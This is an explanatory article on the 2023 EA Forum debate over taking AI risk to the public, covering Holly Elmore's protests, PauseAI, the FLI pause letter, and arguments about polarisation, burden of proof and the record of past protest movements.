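# The 2023 EA Forum debate on AI protests, PauseAI and public opinion

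## How did AI protests become an issue on the EA Forum in 2023?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. They work on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many regard advanced artificial intelligence as the largest such risk. Much of their debate takes place on the EA Forum, a public website where readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a karma score, which helps determine how prominently a post appears. Voting stays open for years, so a karma score should be cited with the date it was recorded.

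In 2023, the Forum's users disagreed over whether their community should raise AI risk with the general public, including through street protests. *Go Mobilize* (Harrison, 2023), a Forum study of what AI campaigners could learn from the movement against genetically modified crops, dates the first public protests over catastrophic AI risk to that year.

Until then, people in AI safety had mostly taken what UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) calls the insider approach. They worked with AI companies, research centres and think tanks to influence safety procedures and government policy, and they were wary of campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. Holly Elmore, who became the best-known organiser of the 2023 protests in the United States, gave her own account of this history in an interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She said the community believed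 that ordinary people didn't engage with the issue, and that a politician who heard about it would think the speaker crazy and stop listening. In her account, that left solving the technical problem themselves and influencing the people who were building the systems, which some tried to do by taking jobs at the companies. Elmore objects to where this strategy led but grants that it made sense at the time.

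### ChatGPT and the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and rival companies hurried to launch similar products. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, responded that month with an open letter, whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, shared the text on the EA Forum on 29 March.

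In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research and development, or for the withdrawal of systems already on the market. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March, and also reported complaints from four experts whose work the letter cited. The letter later passed 30,000 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in the field.

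The laboratories carried on training, but the letter changed how receptive some in EA thought the public was. Newspapers covered the risk of extinction seriously, and pollsters began to ask about a pause and found many people in favour. Elmore told The Inside View that she had followed the subject for about ten years without working on it, and that she started in April 2023, after the letter and the polls. She thought that the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme, had moved. She expected others in AI safety to act on this, and when few did, she decided to do it herself.

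### Elmore's proposal for a moratorium movement

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she helped run the EA groups from 2014 to 2020. In early 2023 she was studying how to reduce the suffering of wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to EA. She has said that she had stopped believing this was a promising cause. She left, and in July 2023 she asked for money on Manifund, a website where people seek donations for charitable projects.

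She wanted to organise a popular movement for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Her main reason was that others were neglecting this approach. Existing groups had committed themselves to other strategies, and some objected on principle to popular messages because such messages lose nuance. She pointed out that environmentalism draws its political strength from non-experts who understand the main issues and vote on them, and that AI safety had no such supporters. She did not want to ask the public to take on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, because she considered it too complex for a mass campaign. She thought "Pause until it's safe" was simple enough for people to repeat without distorting it.

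Elmore also argued from her experience of animal advocacy in a comment on Manifund (2023). Animal campaigners distinguish between an inside game, which seeks change by working within companies and government, and an outside game, which puts pressure on them from outside. The Humane League negotiates with food companies for reforms such as larger cages, and Elmore held that its success depended on louder organisations, such as PETA, that stated the strongest version of their beliefs in public. She argued that AI safety was attempting the inside game with nobody playing the outside game, which often left it at the mercy of the industry. Several people had told her that they were afraid to do things the AI companies disliked, in case the companies stopped cooperating with them. She thought these relationships were worth keeping and did not ask these people to change course, but she wrote that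 someone should be "manning the vanguard".

The plan was loose, and she said so. Her list of possible activities ran from an online forum, press articles and local political work to demonstrations and "stunts", for example suing AI laboratories for building weapons of mass destruction. Through all of these she hoped to shift the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show that a product was safe before going on. The budget came to $85,000 for six months:

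| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary, at San Francisco Bay Area living costs | $50,000 |
| Travel | $10,000 |
| Events, local transport, fees and supplies | $10,000 |
| Buffer | $15,000 |

Elmore admitted that she lacked expertise in machine learning. The technical objection she took most seriously was "hardware overhang". If a moratorium stopped companies from using more computing power while algorithms kept improving, AI capabilities might jump suddenly when it ended. She still thought a moratorium was the best course because she did not expect researchers to solve alignment without more time.

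Manifund operates under American charity law, which limits political advocacy, and Elmore soon worried that her proposal included work it could not fund. On 7 July she rewrote the proposal to cover only activities that a charity could fund. Greg Colbourn, a Forum user who actively supported a pause, had already given her enough to cover two months of expenses. She also opened a public appeal on GoFundMe, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, which by January 2026 showed $7,356 from 33 donors, less than a tenth of the Manifund budget. In a later request for donations, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in EA, would not support her organisation "for political reasons".

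### PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety

People outside the American EA scene had reached similar conclusions. Joep Meindertsma, the Dutch head of a software company, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job on hold to run it. The rapid progress that followed ChatGPT had frightened him. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker (2023), in *Safety First*, a profile in *WIRED*. The group took its name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, and the institute has since become its largest single funder. Instead of the six-month pause the letter called for, PauseAI wants to halt the development of more powerful general AI until people know how to build it safely. Elmore likewise says that by "pause" she means an indefinite and global one. She later founded PauseAI US, which is legally separate from Meindertsma's organisation.

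Nik Samoylov started a separate group, the Campaign for AI Safety, in the same year. It put much of its effort into testing arguments for a moratorium in surveys, trying out billboards and running a radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. Its newsletters, which supporters reposted on the Forum, also publicised other groups' protests. One supporter added that the question of whether to do mass outreach was over because it was already happening, but another member replied that this was not at all obvious.

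AI protests were happening on a small scale in 2023. PauseAI lists eleven between May and August, including ones at Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and the United Nations in New York. The two protests that drew the most attention on the Forum came that autumn.

### The protest at Meta, 29 September

Elmore chose Meta, the owner of Facebook, because of how it distributed its AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Google kept their weights private, and customers sent requests to models on the companies' own computers, where the companies could filter inputs and outputs. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the weights leaked online within weeks, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report excerpted at beSpacific,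 *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. Meta then openly published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2.

The organisers objected to Meta releasing its models' weights because nobody can take such a release back. In an announcement that insideHPC printed as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), they warned that users with the weights could strip out a model's safety training, and that Meta had also released a version of Llama 2 without any. Elmore wanted governments to require proof that an AI is safe before its release, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Her Forum post, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, demanded that Meta stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harms its AI caused.

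This protest was not quite for a pause, and it drew people who did not want one. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who described himself as "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that point, said he would attend because open release might eventually help terrorists. Others disputed the wording, especially the claim that Meta's existing models were "fundamentally unsafe". In a July 2026 copy of the page, the post has 114 karma and the main critical reply, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, has 125. Elmore did change one part of the message. Two days before the event, she dropped her accusation that Meta was falsely calling its models open source, because it was too confusing.

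About 25 people came, by Elmore's count in an interview with The Inside View. They gathered on the pavement at four in the afternoon, which she had chosen so that they could talk to employees on their way home. One banner read "Don't open source doomsday". DailyAI took its explanation of the event from the Forum post. So many reporters were interested that Elmore could hardly keep up. She suspected that many already had things to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion to say them.

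Meta continued to release model weights. In August 2026, it launched a new family of open models and promised to publish the weights of another model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

### The international protest, 21 October

PauseAI timed its next event to precede the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The planned locations kept changing. An early newsletter from the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) listed seven countries, including Israel, Belgium, Italy and Germany, and PauseAI's press release (2023) listed eight. *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023), the final announcement on the Forum, listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen.

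This time the protesters did ask for a halt. They called on policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to apply the rules before training begins, because a capability is hard to control once it exists. They asked companies to support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone, and asked delegates to put safety before economic growth. Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for the prime minister, had already said that a pause would be premature.

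Elmore also posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum whose membership overlaps with EA, and participants reported back there under *TOMORROW*. One estimated that 30 to 40 people had attended in San Francisco, about four fifths of them acquaintances from the local rationalist, EA and AI alignment communities, and that perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by had noticed them in two hours. The participant said a fair number took leaflets, but saw no sign yet of an independent protest movement. By comparison, PauseAI (2026) put turnout at a London march in February 2026 at more than 300, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gave about the same figure for its peak.

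Elmore wrote on LessWrong that the Meta and October protests cost around $2,000 each, excluding her own salary, and that she thought they were already pretty successful for that price. The participant who had estimated the crowd objected that most of the cost fell on the attendees, and that the total exceeded $10,000 if many of them valued their time at $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, two hours for 35 people comes to $7,000, so the higher figure must include some travel or preparation. It also assumes that the attendees would otherwise have worked that Saturday. Others doubted this, and one said they would have paid to attend.

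Elmore promised the two forums a post-mortem on both San Francisco protests. She doesn't seem to have published one, and the closest substitute is her Inside View interview from early 2024, in which she judged the Meta protest the more successful of the two. The October protest got less press coverage than she had hoped, perhaps because the protests were no longer new, and perhaps because a crowd in a park addressing a summit in another country gave reporters no clear conflict to cover. She chose OpenAI's office for her next protest partly for that reason.

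### AI Pause Debate Week

The Forum had meanwhile held a formal debate on the policy behind the protests. Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs the site, announced it on 8 September in *Debate series* (2023). He had recruited eleven people, two of them anonymous, to write as individuals about the value of advocating a pause. The format was loosely based on the essay exchanges in the online magazine Cato Unbound. The first posts appeared on 16 September and the last were due on the 24th, and any user could respond. The blogger Scott Alexander published a summary on 10 October. West expected no consensus and hoped only to clarify the options. Some readers complained that the early posts discussed whether a pause would be good but not whether to campaign for one. Elmore replied that her post would address this. She published it, "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy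 to the Public", on 20 September, hours after her call for the Meta protest. In August 2026 it had 263 karma, the highest score on the list at EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" had the longest discussion, with 167 comments.

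## What was the case for taking AI risk to the public?

In "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public", Elmore defended campaigning in general before she turned to the pause, because she had met many people in EA who doubted that campaigning changes anything. She conceded that causes are hard to prove in social history but thought advocacy had a strong record. Her examples, all American, were the campaign against slavery, the National Woman's Party's pressure on President Wilson over women's right to vote, and the temperance movement, which helped bring about Prohibition. She didn't claim that every such movement had the right goal. She argued that advocacy was worth trying even if it only tips the balance between larger forces, because the stakes of AI were so high and the campaigners so few.

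### What outside pressure was supposed to do

Elmore argued that ChatGPT had removed the reason for working only from the inside. By September 2023 she could cite polls in which most Americans worried about AI and wanted companies to go slowly.

Elmore expected public support to help the insiders. Pressure from voters would make it easier for legislators who wanted to regulate AI to resist the industry's lobbyists. Public support could also help the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested AI companies' models for dangerous abilities. ARC needed the companies' permission and had to worry about losing it. She wrote that the companies might beg ARC to evaluate their work if the public distrusted them enough. Public distrust would also give them more reason to sign voluntary safety pledges, which gained them little in 2023.

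Elmore even counted the slowness of government as an advantage. She cited an estimate that federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete the environmental assessments that American law requires before certain construction projects. Some experts thought AI might become an existential danger within five years, so she would have welcomed a similar delay. One commenter worried that if licensing took that long, the first superintelligence would almost certainly come from somebody who had skipped the procedure. Another replied that any sensible licensing system would also limit access to computing power strictly enough to prevent this. Elmore's argument therefore holds only if the government can enforce the delay.

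Elmore again used animal advocacy as her model. Several people had told her they would prefer "a Humane League for AI" to her protests. She pointed out that the Humane League holds protests too. It also benefits from more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members break into factory farms at night, take animals away and film the conditions. A food company is more willing to promise better treatment of animals when the alternative is worse for the company. The radicals' demands also make the Humane League's look moderate.

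Elmore thought that a movement working almost entirely from the inside confused the public. Most people don't expect someone who fears a technology to take a job building it, and they may suspect that person of being insincere or of wanting rules that favour the industry. She also warned that people who depend on AI companies for a salary or access may come to share the companies' views.

Advocacy was also cheap, and it could draw in people with no training in machine learning or policy, as it had Elmore. It could begin before anyone had drafted a law, because she saw the campaigner's job as showing what the public wants a law to achieve. She predicted that if AI safety people stayed silent, the industry would explain AI to the public instead, and people would grow too attached to its products to accept a pause later.

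### Why "Pause AI"

Elmore had already ruled out alignment as too complex for a mass campaign, and she warned that even a subtle misunderstanding of "Align AI" could lead to bad policy. People want to regulate AI for conflicting purposes, so a politician can't tell from "Regulate AI" which rules to write. "Pause AI" is a single demand, and she thought legislators who misunderstood it were unlikely to do much harm.

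The slogan also suited people who worried about jobs, misinformation or weapons more than extinction. Even if no pause came, Elmore expected the demand to make not building AGI the baseline, so that strict licensing would look like a concession to the industry. A campaigner against fur farming agreed that a plain demand works best and compared "Pause AI" to calling for a ban rather than better conditions. Another supporter leaned towards asking companies to slow down, or to pause only under certain conditions.

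Elmore had also heard that campaigners should wait, because the best time to pause is just before superintelligence, when researchers could study the most relevant models. She replied that nobody knows when that point will come and that stopping so close to it would leave no margin for error. She added that nobody knows how long it takes to win a pause, so even people who want a late pause have a reason to start campaigning early.

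### Who should have to prove what?

Elmore wrote that the "rightful place" for the burden of proving AI safe was with the companies, and a commenter asked her why. The commenter wrote that inventors of almost every technology in history could go ahead without first proving it safe. Governments restricted DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos only after widespread use had revealed the harm. The US Food and Drug Administration did not require proof of safety until 1938. The commenter also distrusted the public's judgment, citing a survey in 20 countries. In almost all of them, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe.

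Some answers were about incentives. One person wrote that the makers of a system are best placed to test it, so letting them leave that work to others is a bad idea, and that builders and toymakers already have to certify their products. The sceptic replied that legislators had based those rules on decades of experience. The other side answered that engineers now list the risks of a project before they build it, and that courts can hold producers liable for dangers they knew about. The sceptic's examples describe how governments have behaved, but that doesn't make it a good approach, since asbestos and leaded petrol harmed a great many people before anyone restricted them.

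Another commenter proposed dividing the burden of proof. Critics would first have to show that a kind of technology could be catastrophic in principle. The commenter thought surveys showed that critics had done this for AI. Each manufacturer would then have to show that its own system was safe. The commenter argued that nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima, or even the first test explosion, before asking the makers of nuclear weapons to show that the risk of an accident was low.

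The sceptic found this reasonable but thought it favoured an agency that approves individual models, because a general pause would also stop harmless products. A defender of the pause answered that a developer could still go ahead by proving a particular model safe, which left little difference between the two proposals. They still disagreed about evidence, because the sceptic considered the case for AI risk too theoretical and wanted to see concrete harms before governments imposed heavy controls.

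Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about the technology's risks, has since argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that regulating AI too much would be a much smaller mistake than regulating it too little, and that a society which stopped development would probably not wait very long to resume it. Her comparison works only for readers who already think the danger is substantial, which is what the sceptic wanted the critics of AI to prove.

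### Was more public support needed?

Another commenter accepted that the polls showed public support, and asked why anyone should build support that already existed. Campaigners could go straight to policymakers, or lobby the industry to soften its opposition. One reply was that telling a pollster your opinion is different from acting on it. Almost half of American adults had told pollsters that they supported a ban on factory farming, but few people would conclude that those adults were ready to push for one. AI safety lacked people who would treat AI as one of the issues that decide their vote. When one researcher's team repeated the factory-farming poll, they found support close to 15%. The researcher expected a smaller gap between stated and real support on AI, and warned against dismissing all high poll numbers.

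Elmore added that support can fade unless someone keeps drawing attention to the issue, and that the industry would keep fighting after any law passed. Others saw no need to choose between contacting politicians and protesting, since a call to a senator's office counts for more when the senator has also seen people in the street making the same demand. The organiser of a local EA group wanted campaigners to start by persuading EA's own members, many of whom doubted the movement's turn towards AI. Another commenter objected that this audience was tiny and already knew the arguments.

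Later accounts mostly support Elmore's side. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia wanted more careful development, but that the issue wasn't yet extremely important to them. PauseAI's leaders reported that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 and asked for more public support. Politicians can also make such requests to put campaigners off politely, so this is weaker evidence than a politician changing their vote after constituents wrote in.

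### Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who agreed with most of Elmore's essay, thought she had missed a more direct use of public opinion than her aim of influencing voters, legislators and companies' reputations. He wanted people to put pressure on the individuals who research, fund, manage and regulate AI. In a comment on her essay and in another 2023 Forum essay, he argued for a moral backlash against the industry. He imagined the public stigmatising reckless developers "socially, sexually, financially, or professionally".

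A backlash of this kind doesn't depend on legislation, and it might discourage talented people from joining AI companies. But it is hard to reconcile with Elmore's hope that outside pressure would strengthen the people inside, because a public that shuns AI developers may also shun the safety researchers who work beside them.

### What other protest movements achieved

Elmore's historical examples were all movements that had won something. Charlie Harrison looked at the history more closely in two studies, which he published on the Forum in October 2023 after a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance. He disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests.

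Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature about genetically modified (GM) crops and surveyed six historians to find out whether protests could bring about an American pause in AI development within about five years. GM crops resembled AI in that powerful companies expected large profits from them and they had not yet caused a disaster. European opinion still turned against them quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In 1997 many governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the big supermarkets removed GM ingredients over the next two years. By June 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new GM crops.

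Harrison thought the campaigners had benefited from events with no logical connection to GM food, such as the outbreak of mad cow disease in 1996 and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997. They had also managed without large crowds. He found no march of tens of thousands in that period, but newspapers covered it when some campaigners occupied Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes.

He concluded that small AI protests could influence opinion but that a pause would be hard to win soon. Campaigners against GM had allies in government, including Green parties, but he knew of no party in power that wanted to pause AI. He thought this outweighed all the reasons for optimism. He advised protesters to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives deciding the matter for everyone. He also suggested an alliance with artists, who were already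 suing AI companies over the use of their work.

Harrison listed several limits to the comparison. A European government could ban a crop by itself, while lasting limits on AI may need an international agreement. GM food offered shoppers few benefits, but more than a quarter of the public already used AI every day. He thought the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s had probably been stronger than the AI lobby, but warned that the balance could soon change. OpenAI was valued at around $30 billion when he wrote. One reader complained that he had left out the scientists' view that Europe was wrong to restrict GM crops. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated them, so sceptics can also cite his best example of successful protest as a case of the public misjudging safety.

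Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, then looked at a wider range of technologies. He was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had argued that technologies as widely useful as electricity always spread in the end. Harrison thought electricity was a poor guide to whether people can restrain AI, because no group of giant companies and rival states had raced to develop it. He looked for technologies with backers and dangers more like those of AI, and with a protest movement against them. He spent between two and five hours on each case and estimated how much the protests had raised the probability of the outcome:

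| Outcome | Increase in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts specific emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's SCoPEx climate experiment cancelled | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Britain's SPICE climate experiment cancelled | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
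| Countries ban ozone-depleting CFC gases, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

The evidence varies widely from case to case. SCoPEx was a plan to study how reflective particles in the stratosphere might cool the Earth. Harvard's advisory committee suspended a test flight in Sweden about a month after environmental groups and the Saami Council, an indigenous organisation, published a letter against it. The timing makes the letter a likely cause, but Harrison noted that a university gives way more easily than a company with billions invested. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. American experts and money did much to bring about the later disarmament, and Harrison took this as support for combining the inside and outside games. The campaign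 against CFCs had help that AI protesters lack, because the manufacturer DuPont saw a chance to profit from selling substitutes.

A few hours' reading can't support estimates this precise, and Harrison called his research shallow. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* also found a flaw in how he had defined his measure. He had subtracted the chance of each outcome without protests from 100%, as if the outcome had been certain because it happened. The current version compares the chances with and without protests. A bigger problem is that he looked for technologies that societies had restrained, so he could show that restraint is possible against strong commercial and military interests, but not how often protesters try and fail.

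### Turnout, money and Elmore's break with EA

PauseAI's protests stayed small for some time after 2023. One in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, about as many as Elmore's San Francisco protests had. The London march of February 2026 peaked at about 300 people, roughly ten times the size of the 2023 protests but still tiny by London standards. Transformer reported that Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, counted 500 people over the whole day.

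The growth came partly from a broader coalition. Pull the Plug, which a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped set up in late 2025, wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Many marchers talked about data centres and water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Harrison had recommended artists as allies but doubted that campaigners against AI's present harms would join a movement about extinction. In London, the two groups marched together. PauseAI's leaders said that people who came because of present harms ended up supporting a pause at the closing assembly. Transformer also reported on marchers with other demands, including a musician who wanted to license legitimate uses of AI, so the turnout doesn't show how many people want a pause.

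PauseAI US put more of its effort into lobbying. At a conference in Washington in 2026, it arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty volunteers. One participant praised the organisation but noticed little outside interest in the protest at the Capitol.

All this cost little compared with other spending on AI safety. In 2023, a commenter on Harrison's work complained that EA organisations would spend tens of millions of dollars on technical research but not tens of thousands on protests. PauseAI's leaders put their global organisation's total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000. By comparison, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which develops talent for AI safety.

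A grant from the Future of Life Institute allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid positions in 2025, when it had more than 600 members. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that his branch cost about £100,000 a year and that the global organisation could cover this only until the end of June 2026. Around that time, the global organisation told Forum readers that its own funds would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, and that with $3.5 million it could hire more regional organisers and run its first paid campaigns.

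It isn't clear whether PauseAI closed that gap. On 25 November, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described such groups as very underfunded and said that more money would be useful within weeks. Vael Gates had founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, and so had first-hand knowledge of the problem but was not neutral.

Elmore had by then stopped looking to EA for much help. In a Forum post raising funds for 2026, she wrote that she no longer considered herself part of the movement. PauseAI US had a staff of three and a projected budget of $440,000, and she hoped to raise $1 million. She accused people in EA of caring more about jobs at AI companies and those companies' opinion of them than about stopping a dangerous technology. She complained that they had stayed away from her protests and then used the low turnout to dismiss a pause. She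 no longer expected to persuade them by argument and thought they would support a pause once it became more popular.

Several readers who sympathised with PauseAI objected that Elmore was blaming people who agreed with her or hadn't made up their minds. One pointed out that the Forum's users had ranked PauseAI US highly in an earlier donation vote and had given many of her posts good karma. Elmore replied that younger and less involved users liked the idea of a pause, much as the general public did. She said the opposition came from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

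## Would protests polarise the issue or damage credibility?

The protest organisers shared many of their critics' doubts. Before the protest of 21 October 2023, Joseph Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma published *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023), a Forum post that consists almost entirely of open questions. They were confident of only one answer, that the risk from AI would be unacceptable if nobody intervened.

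Participants distinguished the value of protesting from the value of a pause. Demanding a pause could make companies try harder on safety even if pausing would be a mistake. It could also turn companies against anyone worried about extinction, even if a pause was a good idea. Participants asked whether protests would make AI a partisan issue and so stall legislation, whether an activist movement could keep its claims accurate, and whether it would use up goodwill that insiders needed in companies and government. Most of the early protesters belonged to EA, so their mistakes might harm EA's reputation even though PauseAI didn't use its name. Employers might also reject applicants who had protested. But participants saw a risk in staying quiet too, because outsiders may wonder why people who expect AI to kill them aren't protesting.

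### Would politicisation come anyway?

Elmore considered politicisation the biggest danger in her own plan. In "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public" she imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI". The phrase would become useless overnight because people would take it as support for Trump, and his opponents would start to favour faster development. She saw little that campaigners could do to rule this out, but she expected politicians to fight over AI whether or not the AI safety community spoke up. Her one precaution was a coalition too broad to assign easily to one side.

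One commenter found this too brief. They argued that politicisation varies in degree and form, and that some forms still let legislators discuss extinction sensibly, so even a small reduction might be worth a lot of work. They also wanted to protect what insiders had already gained. Members of both American parties were making reasonable proposals, the president of the European Commission had raised extinction in the European Parliament, and Britain was about to host its summit. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The commenter asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed it if the pause protests had begun six months earlier.

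A broad coalition also needs language that isn't associated with any political party. Geoffrey Miller pointed out that Americans hear "injustice" as left-wing and "freedom" as right-wing. He thought "this tech could hurt our kids" might appeal more widely, although even mentioning children can sound conservative.

### Reputation and tone

Since April 2023, people had been telling Elmore that whatever one campaigner did would reflect on everyone in AI safety. Most feared the companies would stop cooperating. Some worried clumsy newcomers would damage relationships with officials in Washington.

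Elmore thought this was possible but said she rarely heard the same fear in animal advocacy. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, had celebrated Tyson Foods' investment in a meat-substitute start-up while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. In her experience, radical vegans made people more willing to listen to "the reasonable ones". This is an example of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups help or harm the standing of its moderates. She also thought one group's behaviour would matter less as more people formed their own opinions about AI.

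Other people's experience was less encouraging. Acquaintances had often told the campaigner against fur farming who liked the slogan "Pause AI" that they disliked his organisation's tactics of throwing paint on coats and releasing animals, though it had never done either. About a year later, a Forum user criticised PauseAI for an embarrassing press release. Another user replied that the release seemed to come from Stop AI, a separate group. If regular readers of the Forum confuse the two, the public and legislators probably will too.

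In the same discussion, an anonymous commenter compared AI policy to professional football, where a beginner who joins the team makes it look bad and the other players waste energy guarding against his mistakes. Greg Colbourn replied that none of the professionals was trying to score. The commenter called this completely false but said they couldn't explain why, which makes the insiders' complaint hard to check. Someone else replied that this secrecy was part of the problem.

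A commenter named David thought that Elmore had confused working from outside with being hostile, since Martin Luther King worked from outside but spoke of brotherhood. David guessed that King had done more good for Black Americans than Malcolm X, and that Mercy for Animals had done more for animals than PETA. He argued that hostility makes people think less clearly and invites retaliation, and that a friendly movement can become confrontational more easily than a confrontational one can become friendly. He cited research by Simpson and colleagues (2018), who found that violent protesters lose support because they appear unreasonable. He extended this finding himself, suspecting that hostile but peaceful protesters might lose support in the same way, especially if their cause still seemed a little fringe.

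Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working. But she would not rule out hostility, because she thought it sometimes worked when nothing else did. She argued that people believe they hate PETA while they gradually adopt its views and forget they ever held others. Her one firm limit was that advocates must never use violence.

Later research on climate protests gives some support to both sides. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, a Forum post about polling during a campaign by the British group Just Stop Oil, cites experiments by Simpson and colleagues (2022) in which a radical group increased support for moderate ones. It also cites studies in which extreme actions reduced support even for moderate groups. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study in which extreme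 protests risked turning people against the protesters but might have raised concern about the climate. The broadest test showed people a sample of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests in Britain from 2023 to 2025, chosen so that widely read articles were more likely to appear. Its preliminary finding is the title of Vandeweerdt's write-up, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. None of this work tested an AI protest, and most people had an opinion about the climate long before they saw a disruptive protest.

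### Strict rules instead of a pause

Stephen Clare accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the protesters had chosen the wrong demand. In "Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics", a Forum post revised on 24 October 2023, he told them to learn from the people who block housebuilding in Britain. The most effective of these groups calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not "Pause Housebuilding". In the 1940s it helped to shape a planning system in which builders need permission, which officials grant infrequently and often with onerous conditions. Opponents of a development can say that they favour new houses as long as these are affordable and spare the countryside, even if no builder can meet those conditions and nothing gets built.

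Clare thought these campaigners were wrong about housing but that the same method would suit AI. Companies would have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or even before training it. He suggested independent audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risks and compensation for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. He expected politicians to accept such rules more easily than a halt. He also thought the rules matched the desire for safe progress among most people worried about AI.

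One reader doubted that housing was a useful comparison, because builders are far weaker than AI companies and governments don't compete with one another over housing estates. The reader thought climate campaigning was a closer match. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, which helped make a 2050 target seem moderate. Another reader noted that the successful campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power had openly opposed the technology itself.

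A further objection was that Clare's rule might amount to a pause. He had written that nobody knew how to mitigate the gravest risks, and that a company that can't prove its model safe shouldn't release it. If nobody can prove this, the rule blocks every release. But if companies can satisfy the rule without mitigating those risks, the public may believe the danger has passed and stop supporting the campaign. Clare's proposal is still easier to defend in public, and surveys found somewhat more support for regulation than for a pause. But opponents in the industry would quickly notice that a strict version implied a pause.

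### Slogans, accuracy and careers

Critics of Elmore's Meta protest worried that exaggeration would harm the movement later. Ngo didn't think existing models were dangerous on anything like the scale that concerned AI safety researchers, and he advised Elmore to base her objection to Meta's policy on what future models might do. Another commenter warned that a history of false alarms might hurt proposals to reduce existential risk five or ten years later. An experienced animal campaigner replied that the public doesn't register such distinctions and that precision matters more when people draft laws. Someone else said that alarmist climate protesters hadn't discredited climate scientists.

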